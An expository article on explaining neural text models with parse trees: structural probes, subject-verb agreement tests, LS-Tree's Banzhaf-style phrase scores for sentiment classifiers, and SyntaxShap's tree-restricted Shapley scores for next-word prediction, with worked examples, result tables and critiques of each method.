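# Explaining neural networks for text through parse trees

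## Parse trees, activations and what an explanation claims

A parse tree is a diagram of a sentence's grammatical structure. It shows which words belong together and which depend on which others. Linguists draw these trees by hand, and programs called parsers produce them automatically. Over the last decade, researchers have also used parse trees to explain neural networks that process text. The behaviour of these networks comes from millions or billions of learned numbers that nobody can read directly. Some researchers take a tree from a parser and divide the credit for a network's prediction among the tree's branches. Others look for the tree in the numbers the network computes on the way to its output.

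### Two trees for one sentence

Readers of "The chef who ran to the store was out of food" understand that the chef lacks food, even though the sentence contains the exact words "the store was out of food". How the words group determines who lacks food. Grouping can also be ambiguous, as in the Groucho Marx joke that opens Jurafsky and Martin's (2026) textbook chapter, *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing*: "One morning I shot an elephant in my pajamas." The phrase "in my pajamas" can go with the shooting or with the elephant, and each reading has its own tree.

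A constituency tree shows the grouping directly. Its nodes are phrases, and each phrase consists of smaller phrases or single words:

```
sentence
├─ noun phrase: The chef who ran to the store
│  ├─ noun phrase: The chef
│  └─ relative clause: who ran to the store
│     ├─ who
│     └─ verb phrase: ran to the store
│        ├─ ran
│        └─ prepositional phrase: to the store
│           ├─ to
│           └─ noun phrase: the store
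└─ verb phrase: was out of food
   ├─ was
   └─ prepositional phrase: out of food
      ├─ out
      └─ prepositional phrase: of food
```

A dependency tree has no phrase nodes. Every node is a word, and every word except one hangs from the word it depends on, its head:

```
was
├─ chef
│  ├─ The
│  └─ ran
│     ├─ who
│     └─ to
│        └─ store
│           └─ the
└─ out
   └─ of
      └─ food
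```

The root is the word without a head, here "was". The depth of a word is the number of links between it and the root, so "chef" has depth 1 and "store" has depth 4. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path that joins them. "Chef" and "was" are one link apart although five words separate them, while "store" is next to "was" but four links away.

Hewitt and Manning (2019) point out in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* that the distance between each pair of words and the depth of each word are enough to rebuild a parse tree. Two words at distance 1 are neighbours in the tree, and the deeper one is the dependent. Researchers can therefore represent the tree as a table of numbers and compare it with whatever a network computes.

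The two kinds of tree overlap but are not equivalent. Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, compared them on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English sentences with trees. They found that 97% of the word groups under a branch of a dependency tree also form a phrase in the constituency tree, but only 54% of constituency phrases match a branch of the dependency tree. In the chef sentence, the phrases "The chef", "ran to the store" and "was out of food" match no branch exactly.

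There is also no single correct dependency tree for a sentence. The tree above follows Stanford Dependencies, the scheme Hewitt and Manning used. Universal Dependencies, which annotates many languages in the same way, treats "California" as the head in "Bill is from California" and makes "is" depend on it. Under that rule, "food" would be the root of the chef sentence, and "chef" and "was" would be two links apart. A network that scores badly against one scheme may therefore be organising the sentence in a way that fits another.

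### From words to activations

A neural network does arithmetic, so each word must be represented as a vector, a list of numbers. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (Linzen and Baroni, 2020) gives a toy example with three numbers per word: (1, 2.5, 3) for "table", (1.2, 2.5, 2.8) for "desk" and (2.1, −3, 4) for "dog". Words with similar meanings or similar surroundings get similar vectors. Real vectors are much longer, and many models split rare words into pieces and give each piece a vector.

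The network passes these vectors through a stack of layers, where the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Each layer contains many units. A unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. If this function is σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ outputs σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ).

In the models most relevant here, each layer produces a vector for every word, called an activation. At the bottom of the network, the vector for "store" contains no information about the rest of the sentence. Higher layers mix in information from the other words, so the activation for "store" comes to depend on "chef" and the rest of the sentence. They do this through attention, which takes weighted sums over the vectors of other words. Networks that rely on attention to carry information between words are called transformers.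 The older LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a sentence from left to right and compresses everything so far into a single running state.

Nobody sets the weights by hand. Training begins with random weights, compares the network's output with the expected output, and nudges the weights to shrink the difference, over and over. For BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, the expected output is a missing word: the procedure masks some of the words in a text, and the network fills them in from the words on both sides. GPT-style models, the family behind today's chatbots, predict the next word from the preceding words alone. (In such a model the activation for "chef" cannot depend on "was", which comes later, so any trace of the link between them has to sit at "was" or beyond.)

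The text itself supplies the right answers for both kinds of training. Parse trees are not in the input or the expected output, and the architecture has no component dedicated to them. If a tree turns up in the activations, it is there because it helped predict words.

### Why word prediction might teach syntax

A parse tree could help a model predict how a text continues. The blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a companion to Hewitt and Manning's paper, gives two possible continuations of a story that opens with the chef sentence. In one, the chef finds no food and tries another store. In the other, the chef stocks up and returns to the restaurant. Only the second fits well, because the chef, not the store, had run out of food. A model that links "was" to "store" will give too much probability to the first.

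Subject-verb agreement offers a cleaner test. An English verb in the present tense agrees in number with its subject, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the singular noun "cabinet" stands between the plural subject "keys" and its verb. An intervening noun like this, which differs in number from the subject and could lead to the wrong verb form, is called an attractor. The rule "agree with the nearest noun" gives the wrong verb here. The dependency tree gives the right one because "keys" is one link from "are" and "cabinet" is further away.

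Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, turned this into the test that most later work builds on. They collected about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia, cut each one off just before a present-tense verb, and trained a small LSTM to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. It erred in only 0.83% of cases. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a version that received only the nouns still got around 95% right. In most sentences, the nearest noun is the subject. The gap was much wider when the last noun before the verb was an attractor. The full network then erred about 6% of the time, and the nouns-only versions 40% or more. With four attractors in a row, the full network still chose correctly in more than 80% of sentences.

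That network was trained explicitly on verb number. When Linzen and colleagues trained an LSTM only to predict the next word, it did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. A far larger next-word model from Google, with about a billion weights, made errors on 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that networks do not learn agreement from word prediction alone.

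Later work overturned this conclusion. As Linzen and Baroni recount, Kristina Gulordava and colleagues showed in 2018 that LSTMs trained only to predict the next word handled agreement well in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. Accuracy dropped only mildly on grammatical nonsense like "colorless green ideas", where meaning gives no help. In *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, Goldberg (2019) masked the verb and compared BERT's scores for the singular and plural forms. BERT scored the correct form higher in 96 to 97% of the Wikipedia sentences, whether they had one attractor or four. These results are only loosely comparable with those from 2016, since BERT was trained on more text and also had access to the words after the verb. Goldberg also removed "is" and "are" from the test set because later words can reveal which one is correct. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language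 Models* (2022) explains that for GPT-style models, the test sentence has to stop at the verb.

A model can score well on agreement without relying only on grammar. *Does BERT really agree?* (2022) controlled both the construction and the meaningfulness of the sentences, and found that attractors disturb BERT when the sentence doesn't make sense. BERT's success therefore came partly from knowing which nouns and verbs usually go together. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, followed small GPT-style models through training and found that they learned agreement in stages. At first the models preferred the more frequent form, such as "is" over "are", whatever the subject. Next they relied on the word just before the verb, so accuracy fell on sentences with attractors and rose on others. Accuracy rose on both kinds of sentence only after that. The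 later stages may consist of using longer and longer stretches of preceding text, which would not require a parse tree.

There is also evidence on the other side. Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, taught invented nouns to two small models that accept both images and text. The captions were identical apart from the nouns, so only the pictures, which showed one creature or several, indicated whether a noun was singular or plural. Training changed only the vectors of the new nouns. Both models then chose the right verb more often than chance with up to three attractors, though accuracy fell as attractors were added. Memorised pairs of nouns and verbs cannot explain this, but a cruder rule could. The subject was the first noun in every test sentence, so a model that always made the verb agree with the first noun would have scored perfectly.

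Errors are no easier to interpret than successes, because a slip doesn't show that a network lacks grammar any more than it shows that a person does. People also sometimes write "the keys to the cabinet is", and *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) found that language models reproduce the human pattern of attraction in sentences with this kind of prepositional phrase.

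### Three claims and the evidence for each

Agreement tests measure only behaviour, and they concern only one link in the tree, between subject and verb. Explanations built on parse trees usually include claims that go beyond this, and it is often unclear how far.

The most modest claim is that the tree organises an explanation for a reader. An importance score measures how much a word or phrase contributed to one prediction, and the tree shows which words to take together, so that "who ran to the store" can have one score instead of five. Testing this claim requires people, who should understand or anticipate the network's behaviour better with the tree than without it. The scores need a separate check for faithfulness, meaning that they reflect what the network computes rather than just looking plausible. For example, deleting a phrase with a high score should change the prediction more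 than deleting one with a low score. None of this requires the network to represent syntax. Scores on a parser's tree might give a readable and accurate explanation even of a classifier that just adds up a value for each word and ignores word order.

A bolder claim is that the activations contain the tree. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small model trained to predict a linguistic property from the activations while the network itself stays fixed. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, for example, predicts tree distances. To support the claim, a probe has to succeed on new sentences and do clearly better than the same probe on activations that cannot contain learned syntax. Arps and colleagues rebuilt constituency trees from the activations of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and scored 82.6% on a measure that penalises both missing and spurious phrases, but a baseline with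 random representations still reached 51.4%. A probe's failure is also inconclusive, because the activations may store the tree in a form the probe cannot extract.

The claim that the network uses the tree is stronger still, because activations can contain information that doesn't affect the output. Testing it requires an intervention, in which researchers deliberately change the activations and observe how the prediction changes. Suppose the sentence begins "The chef who ran to the stores", and a researcher alters the activations so that they encode "stores" as the subject of the coming verb. If the network relies on that part of the tree, probability should move from "was" to "were", and by more than it does after an equally large but arbitrary change, since almost any large enough change will alter what a network predicts.

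## Scoring the phrases of a sentiment classifier with LS-Tree

A sentiment classifier reads a text, such as a film review, and outputs the probability that it is positive or negative. *LS-Tree* (Chen and Jordan, 2019) uses constituency trees to explain such classifiers. It runs the classifier on each phrase of a sentence separately, then works out how much each word contributed and where the effect of a phrase differs from the sum of its parts. It needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so it works on both BERT and a model that just adds up word weights.

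### From phrase values to word scores

A parser first draws the constituency tree. Each node, from the single words at the leaves up to the whole sentence, gives a set of words. For each set S, the classifier reads the sentence with blanks in place of all the other words. The blanks are zero padding or some other placeholder. Let f(S) be the logarithm of the probability that the classifier then gives to a chosen class, and f(∅) the same quantity when every word is blank. The value of the set is

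v(S) = f(S) − f(∅)

A positive value means that these words push the classifier towards the chosen class. LS-Tree then looks for one score ψᵢ per word, so that the scores inside each node add up to the node's value as closely as possible. It minimises the sum of squared errors over all nodes of the tree:

Σ_S [v(S) − Σ_{i∈S} ψᵢ]²

The phrase "not good" is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose that, for the positive class, v(not) = −0.5, v(good) = 2 and v(not good) = −1.5. With a as the score of "not" and b as the score of "good", the quantity to minimise is

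(−0.5 − a)² + (2 − b)² + (−1.5 − a − b)²

Setting both derivatives to zero gives 2a + b = −2 and a + 2b = 0.5, so a = −1.5 and b = 1. The fit misses each of the three values by 1. The score for "good" is half its stand-alone value, and the score for "not" is three times as negative as its stand-alone value, because the fit also tries to bring the sum of the two scores close to the phrase's value of −1.5. If the classifier were additive, v(not good) would be 1.5, and the scores would stay at −0.5 and 2 with no error.

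The parse tree reduces computation because the classifier runs only once per node. A tree over twenty words has at most 39 nodes if every phrase has two or more parts, whereas twenty words can form more than a million different sets.

### Coalitions of words and the Banzhaf value

Game theory has a standard way to pose this problem. The words are players, a set of words is a coalition, and v gives the worth of each coalition. The question is how to divide the worth fairly among players who may be worth more or less together than apart. The Banzhaf value gives each player its average contribution over all coalitions of the other players. With d words, it is

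φᵢ = (1/2^(d−1)) Σ_{S without i} [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight, whereas in the better-known Shapley value the weight depends on the coalition's size. *Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) gives the equal weighting as a reason why many find the Banzhaf value more intuitive.

Only the Banzhaf value has all four properties that Chen and Jordan list. First, two words that change the value of every coalition, or set of words, by the same amount get the same score. Second, a word that always adds its stand-alone value gets that value as its score. Third, a word's score depends only on how much it changes the value of each coalition. Fourth, when two words are merged into one player, the merged player's score is the sum of the two words' scores. Chen and Jordan present LS-Tree as an extension of the Banzhaf value to games where the only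 available coalitions are the phrases of the parse tree. LS-Tree treats the value of any other coalition as the sum of its words' scores.

LS-Tree is less closely linked to the Banzhaf value than its theorem suggests. The tree for "not good" contains every non-empty coalition, so LS-Tree's scores should equal the Banzhaf values. "Not" contributes −0.5 on its own and −3.5 when it joins "good", so its Banzhaf value is −2. "Good" contributes 2 on its own and −1 when it joins "not", so its value is 0.5. LS-Tree gave −1.5 and 1.0 instead, because its formula has no constant term. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves that a least-squares fit over all coalitions yields the Banzhaf values when it includes a free constant term. When all coalitions are available, leaving out the constant shifts every word's score by the same amount, here 0.5, so the words keep their ranking. Liu and colleagues get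 the exact values without a constant by coding a word's presence as +½ and its absence as −½, instead of 1 and 0.

Adding one word to the example leads to a more serious problem. Suppose the phrase becomes "is not good", grouped as "is" plus "not good", and "is" has no effect, so that v(is) = 0 and v(is not good) = −1.5. The least-squares scores are then −0.375 for "is", −1.625 for "not" and 0.875 for "good". The word "is" gets a negative score even though it never changes the output, which violates the second of the four properties.

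### Interaction as departure from additivity

Word scores alone can't show that "not" reverses "good", so LS-Tree scores interactions separately. Chen and Jordan define interactions as departures from additivity. The most direct measure would be the phrase's value minus the values of its words, v(not good) − v(not) − v(good) = −3. Chen and Jordan instead measure how much the phrase changes the word scores, using an adaptation of Cook's distance, a statistic from linear regression that measures how much the fitted coefficients change when one data point is removed.

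In LS-Tree, the data points are the nodes. To score a node, Chen and Jordan first remove all the nodes above it, because those larger phrases contain the same words and removing the node alone would change the fit little. They then compare the fits with and without the node. The signed interaction score is the sum of the changes in the word scores, and the absolute score is the Euclidean distance between the two sets of word scores. For example, the scores of "not" and "good" are −0.5 and 2 without the top node, and −1.5 and 1 with it. Each changes by −1, so the signed score is −2 and the absolute score is √2, about 1.41. For the additive classifier, the word scores don't change, so both interaction scores are zero.

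For a phrase of k single words, the signed score is the gap multiplied by k/(k + 1), here two thirds of −3. In larger phrases, an interaction low in the tree can also affect the scores of the nodes above it. For example, the parts "is" and "not good" of "is not good" combine additively, since 0 + (−1.5) = −1.5, but the top node gets a signed score of −0.625. This is because no pair of word scores can fit "not good" exactly, and the top node adds the same misfit to the sum again. Single words have no parts that could interact, so LS-Tree uses v of the word as the score of a leaf.

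### What the scores revealed about four classifiers

Chen and Jordan compared four models. The simplest, a bag of words, learns one fixed weight per word and adds up the weights, ignoring word order. The others were a CNN (convolutional neural network), which detects patterns in short runs of neighbouring words; an LSTM that reads the text in both directions; and BERT. Chen and Jordan trained each model on three sets of reviews: the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), with sentences of about 20 words, and the much longer film reviews from IMDB and business reviews from Yelp. When a text had several sentences, they parsed each one separately and joined the trees under one extra node.

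They first correlated each model's LS-Tree word scores with the weights of the bag-of-words model:

| Model | SST | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CNN | 0.591 | 0.442 | 0.683 |
| LSTM | 0.580 | 0.552 | 0.684 |
| BERT | 0.465 | 0.321 | 0.476 |

On all three datasets, BERT's scores correlate least with a fixed list of word weights. Chen and Jordan interpret this as a sign of nonlinearity, which is probably part of the explanation. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) proves that even a single-layer transformer cannot exactly reproduce an additive model for texts of every length. But a purely additive network with different word weights would also have a correlation below 1. A low correlation also doesn't imply a better classifier. On IMDB, where BERT's correlation was lowest, its accuracy was 93%, compared with 94% for the bag-of-words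 model.

The interaction scores are more direct evidence. In "Funny but perilously slight", BERT's word scores have a correlation of 0.938 with the linear weights, but the highest signed interaction is at the node that joins "funny" to "but perilously slight", a contrast that a bag of words cannot represent. Chen and Jordan also ranked the nodes of each sentence by interaction score and measured how far the top-ranked ones were above the leaves. BERT's top-ranked nodes were highest on average, followed by the CNN's and the LSTM's. Some of that height may be an artefact, since interactions inside a phrase also raise the scores of the nodes above it.

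The scale of f also affects the scores. Chen and Jordan define f as a log probability, which can't rise above zero, so each additional piece of evidence for the chosen class has less effect. Consider a linear classifier that starts at 50% and has two positive words, each adding 2 to the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Each word alone adds 0.57 to the log probability, but together they add only 0.67. LS-Tree would report a signed interaction of about −0.30, even though the classifier simply sums the two words' contributions to the log-odds. The exact zeros that Chen and Jordan report for the bag of words fit its linear score, not its log probability. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) also scores coalitions of words but uses log-odds, which avoids this problem.

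#### "Not", "but" and "while"

Chen and Jordan then looked at words that reverse or contrast, such as "not", "but", "although" and "despite". If a model has learned what "not" does, the interaction should be at the node just above it, where it combines with its neighbours. They divided each score by the model's average over all nodes, so 1 is typical for that model:

| Dataset | Model | Node above "not" | "not" alone | Node above "but" | "but" alone |
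|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | CNN | 1.673 | 4.592 | 1.694 | 1.444 |
| SST | LSTM | 1.746 | 2.580 | 1.502 | 0.453 |
| SST | BERT | 1.714 | 4.383 | 2.148 | 1.760 |
| IMDB | CNN | 1.050 | 0.819 | 3.442 | 0.021 |
| IMDB | LSTM | 0.960 | 3.087 | 2.222 | 0.524 |
| IMDB | BERT | 1.616 | 2.057 | 3.390 | 1.800 |
| Yelp | CNN | 2.287 | 3.467 | 2.454 | 0.932 |
| Yelp | LSTM | 2.173 | 5.950 | 1.712 | 1.676 |
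| Yelp | BERT | 1.384 | 2.106 | 2.448 | 0.658 |

All three networks reacted strongly to the phrases that "but" joins. The results for "not" are less favorable, because the word alone also got a high score almost everywhere. The networks seem to have partly learned to treat "not" itself as a sign of sentiment. Chen and Jordan suspect that the word occurs unevenly in positive and negative reviews, which would make this a useful shortcut. BERT's scores of 4.383 for "not" alone and 1.714 for its combination with another word don't show that the shortcut outweighs the combination, because a leaf gets its full value as its score, while a two-word phrase gets only 0.47 times its gap on the absolute scale.

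Dividing by the average score also affects comparisons between models. On Yelp, BERT has the lowest ratio above "not", and Chen and Jordan conclude that the CNN and LSTM catch up with BERT on this dataset, perhaps because of its 560,000 training reviews. But BERT's average score is far higher than theirs. Multiplying each ratio by the model's average score gives about 1.03 for BERT, 0.49 for the LSTM and 0.37 for the CNN.

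The word "while" can express contrast or time. In a Yelp review with the contrastive clause "while the place has a great reputation", the node above "while" scored 2.167 for BERT. The node scored 0.062 in a review where people walked while snow blew in their faces, and 0.082 in one where meat had been "sitting out for a while". Chen and Jordan report that scores for all three networks are above average for the contrastive use and below average for the others. The LSTM scores contradict this, with 2.155 for the contrast and 1.761 for the snow. The BERT scores differ greatly, but they come from three sentences that differ in much more than the meaning of "while". Only the contrastive clause contains an obviously positive phrase, "great reputation", that "while" could weaken. Sentences that differ only in the sense of "while" would be a fairer test.

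#### A sign of overfitting

The last experiment used the scores to detect overfitting, which happens when a model learns patterns in its training data that do not hold in new text. In an overfitted BERT model, the interaction scores varied more on test sentences than on training sentences. Chen and Jordan compared the average variance of the scores on the two sets as the CNN, LSTM and BERT trained. At each stage, they took 300 texts from each set and shuffled them between the sets 50,000 times to see how often a difference as large as the observed one arose by chance. The p-value fell below 0.05 when overfitting began.

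They propose this as a signal to stop training that needs no labels for the held-out texts. The pattern held for all three networks, but they do not explain it or test whether a simpler statistic, such as the spread of the predicted probabilities, would work equally well. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the diagnostic works because of the parse tree.

### Inputs the classifier never saw in training

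LS-Tree derives every number from running the classifier on a sentence with most of its words blanked out. A classifier trained on complete reviews can behave strangely on such inputs, which were not in its training data. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) describes a procedure that removes the least important words one at a time while the prediction stays the same. Often only one or two words remained, and they looked like nonsense to people, but the model was as confident as before. The same happened in sentiment analysis. A high value for a fragment may therefore occur because the model is confident on almost any input.

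Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give the most careful version of this objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They accept that the scores are correct in a narrow sense, since the model's output did change when the words were replaced. But they argue that people expect an importance score to reflect what a model learned from data. They imagine a BERT model trained to classify single words, and researchers who explain it by replacing the word with a mask symbol. The explanation depends on the model's output for the mask. Because the mask never occurred in training, that output depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings.

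LS-Tree can run into the same problem because it subtracts f(∅), the output for a completely blank text, from every value. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023), normally trained classifiers did worse on fully masked texts than a rule that always picks the most common class. If f(∅) in the "not good" example were higher by 1, all three values would fall by 1, and the interaction score would change from −2 to −1.33 even though the classifier's response to the actual words was the same.

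The type of blank also matters. Hase and colleagues removed random words from the inputs of ten BERT models trained on SST and compared several replacements. Accuracy was up to 10.45 percentage points lower with zero vectors than with mask symbols. They recommend training the classifier from the start on each example together with a copy that keeps only 5 to 50% of its words. This improved accuracy on incomplete inputs by up to 22.9 points and lowered it by 0.7 points on normal ones, averaged over six datasets. The method requires retraining, so it can't fix explanations of a classifier that is already in use. Deletion tests, the usual check on whether importance scores are faithful, have the same problem because they also remove words.

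LS-Tree takes its fragments from the parse tree, so they are phrases such as "perilously slight", which are closer to real text than random combinations of words, but this doesn't guarantee that the classifier's outputs are sensible. *Banzhaf Power in Hierarchical Voting Games* (2025), which also combines a constituency parser with a sentiment classifier, acknowledges that the classifier may misjudge parts of a sentence.

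### A tree from outside the network

The classifier never receives the tree, and the parser alone decides which groups of words get a score. Chen and Jordan used the same parser for all four models, so differences between the models' scores do reflect the models. However, the sentence about shooting an elephant in pajamas has two possible trees, so LS-Tree could produce two different explanations of the same network. Chen and Jordan also did not repeat their experiments with random trees over the same words. Without that comparison, a high score at the node above "but" shows that the words under that node have a joint effect, not that the network itself groups them this way.

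LS-Tree also cannot isolate interactions that cross phrase boundaries. *SPEX* (2025), a method that masks arbitrary combinations of words, uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Here "never" cancels "fails", but "never fails" is not a phrase in the constituency tree. LS-Tree therefore never runs the classifier on those two words alone, and the smallest node that contains both also contains "to impress". An interaction between the two words can affect the scores of larger nodes, but LS-Tree cannot attribute it to the pair. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) built trees from the classifier's own interactions instead of a parser. In "a waste of good performance", it found that the most important group was "waste of good", which no standard constituency tree contains.

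Allowing only groups of adjacent words has similar drawbacks even without a parser. *PE* (2024) warns that it can miss long-range dependencies, and *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (2023) points out that related spans may lie in different parts of the input. Dropping the restriction requires more computation. The method in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022), for example, needs about n² importance scores for a text of n words. Dropping it may still be the better choice for short texts. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* evaluated every combination of up to eight units and found that single words and pairs were enough to account for a decision. That leaves little need to score large phrases, although the pairs that matter need not be neighbours in a parse tree.

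Chen and Jordan accept the restriction because the number of possible interactions grows exponentially with sentence length and because, they argue, people are unlikely to accept arbitrary combinations of words as valid explanations. They therefore start from groups that people can interpret and extrapolate to the rest. Their argument about readability is plausible, but they did not test it on readers. The restriction also doesn't make the explanation more faithful, because LS-Tree assumes additivity for the combinations it leaves out.

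## Explaining next-word predictions with SyntaxShap

LS-Tree explains classifiers, which choose between a handful of labels, whereas a language model chooses each next word from tens of thousands of candidates. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024) used dependency trees to explain these choices in *SYNTAXSHAP*. Their method, SyntaxShap, scores each word of a sentence by how much it contributed to the model's next-word prediction. Like LS-Tree, it treats words as players in a game and hides some of them from the model. But it starts from the Shapley value and uses the tree to determine which sets of words to compare.

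### The Shapley value of a word

Imagine that the words of a sentence become visible to the model one at a time, in random order. Each new word changes the probability of the predicted next word. A word's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders. Let f(S) be the probability of the predicted word when the model sees only the words in the set S. In a sentence of n words, the Shapley value of word i is

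φᵢ = Σ_{S without i} [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. In "dogs chase cats", the word "cats" can join four sets: the empty set, {dogs}, {chase} and {dogs, chase}. It comes first in two of the six possible orders and last in two others, so the four sets have weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3.

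Whatever order the words are added in, the changes add up to the difference between the probability with the full sentence and the probability with no words, so the Shapley values do too. Game theorists call this property efficiency, and *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) calls it local accuracy. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, applies the Shapley value to machine-learning models. Most versions of SHAP estimate the Shapley values from a sample of the possible sets of words, because the number of sets doubles with each additional word.

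### Only the sets that the tree allows

SyntaxShap numbers the levels of the dependency tree from the root down. An allowed set contains every word above some level, any selection of the words on that level, and nothing below it. In "dogs chase cats", the root "chase" is on level 1 and the two nouns are on level 2. "Cats" can join the empty set, {chase} and {dogs, chase}, but not {dogs}, which lacks the verb above "dogs". SyntaxShap compares f with and without "cats" for each of the three allowed sets and gives the comparisons equal weight. The root can join only the empty set, so its score is f({chase}) − f(∅).

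This saves a lot of computation in longer sentences. For the eleven-word sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", the Shapley value requires 11,264 comparisons, while SyntaxShap requires 115. The saving is smaller when many words share a level, because SyntaxShap still goes through every combination of words on that level.

SyntaxShap violates two of the four axioms that characterise the Shapley value, efficiency and symmetry. Suppose that the model gives some next word a probability of 0.4 if it sees both "chase" and "cats", and 0.1 otherwise. The Shapley values are 0.15 for "chase", 0.15 for "cats" and 0 for "dogs", which add up to the full difference of 0.3. SyntaxShap gives "cats" 0.2 and the other two words 0. These scores don't add up to 0.3, which violates efficiency. "Chase" and "cats" also play identical roles but get different scores, which violates symmetry. SyntaxShap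 guarantees symmetry only for words on the same level of the parse tree. The other two axioms still hold: a word that never changes the output gets zero, and if two models' outputs are added together, so are their scores.

The loss of efficiency comes from the missing sets and the equal weights. Amara and colleagues attribute it to the nonlinearity of language models, but Shapley values are efficient for any function. They also point out that the axioms can work against selecting the right features, which is a fair defence if the goal is only to rank words. The zero for "chase" is harder to defend. A word's score never includes its effect when words from lower levels are already visible, so a verb that matters only together with its object scores zero.

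SyntaxShap's definition depends only on the depth of each word in the tree, not on which word it is attached to, so two trees with different links but the same depths would produce identical scores. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) describes it as treating related tokens as coherent units, but words on the same level can enter a set together even if they belong to different branches, as "to" and "food" do in the chef sentence. The model receives "the" and "store" together only when it receives the whole sentence.

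A weighted variant, SyntaxShap-W, divides each score by the word's level. The root keeps its full score, words on level 2 keep half and words on level 3 keep a third. Amara and colleagues justify this by saying that the words at the top are the syntactic foundation of the sentence. That is an assumption about English, and the weighting builds it into scores that should measure how much each word matters to the model.

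### Keeping half the words

There are two common ways to test importance scores by deleting words. Sufficiency tests keep only the high-scoring words and check whether the prediction stays the same. Comprehensiveness tests remove those words and check whether the prediction changes. An explanation can do well on one and badly on the other, for example when two words carry the same information and either alone is enough for the prediction.

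Amara and colleagues tested sufficiency on GPT-2 and the larger Mistral 7B. They cut the last word off each sentence, let the model predict the next one, and then hid the lower-scoring half of the remaining words. They hid a word by setting its attention weight to zero, so the model could not use it. (*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) uses the same technique for models that process images and text.) They then added up the probability lost by the ten next words that had been most likely for the full input, where a smaller total is better.

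The sentences came from three datasets: general statements (Generics), everyday stories split into single sentences (ROCStories), and 534 short sentences in pairs that differ by a negation (Negation). The comparison methods were LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for sentences with words randomly removed; feature ablation, which removes one word at a time; SampleShapley, which estimates Shapley values by adding words in random orders; and Partition, a faster SHAP method that groups words hierarchically.

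| Method | Mistral, Negation | Mistral, Generics | Mistral, ROCStories | GPT-2, Negation | GPT-2, Generics | GPT-2, ROCStories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.574 | 0.711 | 0.657 | 0.501 | 0.572 | 0.578 |
| LIME | 0.577 | 0.689 | 0.660 | 0.555 | 0.590 | 0.591 |
| Feature ablation | 0.594 | 0.760 | 0.705 | 0.239 | 0.257 | 0.253 |
| SampleShapley | 0.684 | 0.786 | 0.723 | 0.251 | 0.283 | 0.284 |
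| Partition | 0.599 | 0.708 | 0.667 | 0.462 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.499 | 0.638 | 0.612 | 0.273 | 0.350 | 0.357 |
| SyntaxShap-W | 0.449 | 0.674 | 0.637 | 0.259 | 0.429 | 0.414 |

On Mistral, the two versions of SyntaxShap have the best (lowest) scores on every dataset. On GPT-2, plain feature ablation is best on every dataset, with 0.239 against SyntaxShap's 0.273 on the negation sentences and a wider gap on the other two. Weighting words by their level in the parse tree helps only on the negation sentences, which average about five and a half tokens and contain only 99 distinct tokens. It makes the results worse on Generics and ROCStories for both models, which is evidence against the idea that words near the root generally deserve more weight.

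Oddly, all four competing methods do worse than random scores in the table's Mistral column for negation, and the same happens on ROCStories. SampleShapley, which estimates the quantity that SyntaxShap modifies, is the worst method on all three Mistral datasets, yet on GPT-2 it loses only about half as much probability as random scores do. Shapley values seem unlikely to be informative about one model and misleading about the other, so the test on Mistral probably partly measures something else, such as whether the remaining words still form text the model can use.

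If so, SyntaxShap might perform better because its top-ranked words preserve more of the sentence's basic structure, regardless of how the model uses them. A simple control would be to rank words by tree level alone, without running the model. Amara and colleagues did not include this baseline or one with shuffled trees, so their results do not show that the dependency tree caused the improvement. Another weakness is that the measure adds up signed changes, so it would be zero if the model's first and second choices swapped probabilities, even though the prediction had changed.

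Explanations that do worse than random are not peculiar to this experiment. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compared the top fifth of the words in an explanation with 50 random sets of the same size. They covered seven language models, including GPT-2 and Mistral, and four English datasets. When they deleted the other words, the explanation lost to most of the random sets in 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and method. (The methods used attention weights and gradients, not Shapley values.)

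Their example of a film review shows how much the result depends on the way words are removed. A model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, and an empty text gets 0.50. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, so they preserve (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the signal. If words from other reviews fill the gaps, the score falls to 0.61 and the share to 39%. In one case, attention scores for a Llama model beat 86.4% of the random sets when words were deleted, but only 42.6% when other words filled the gaps.

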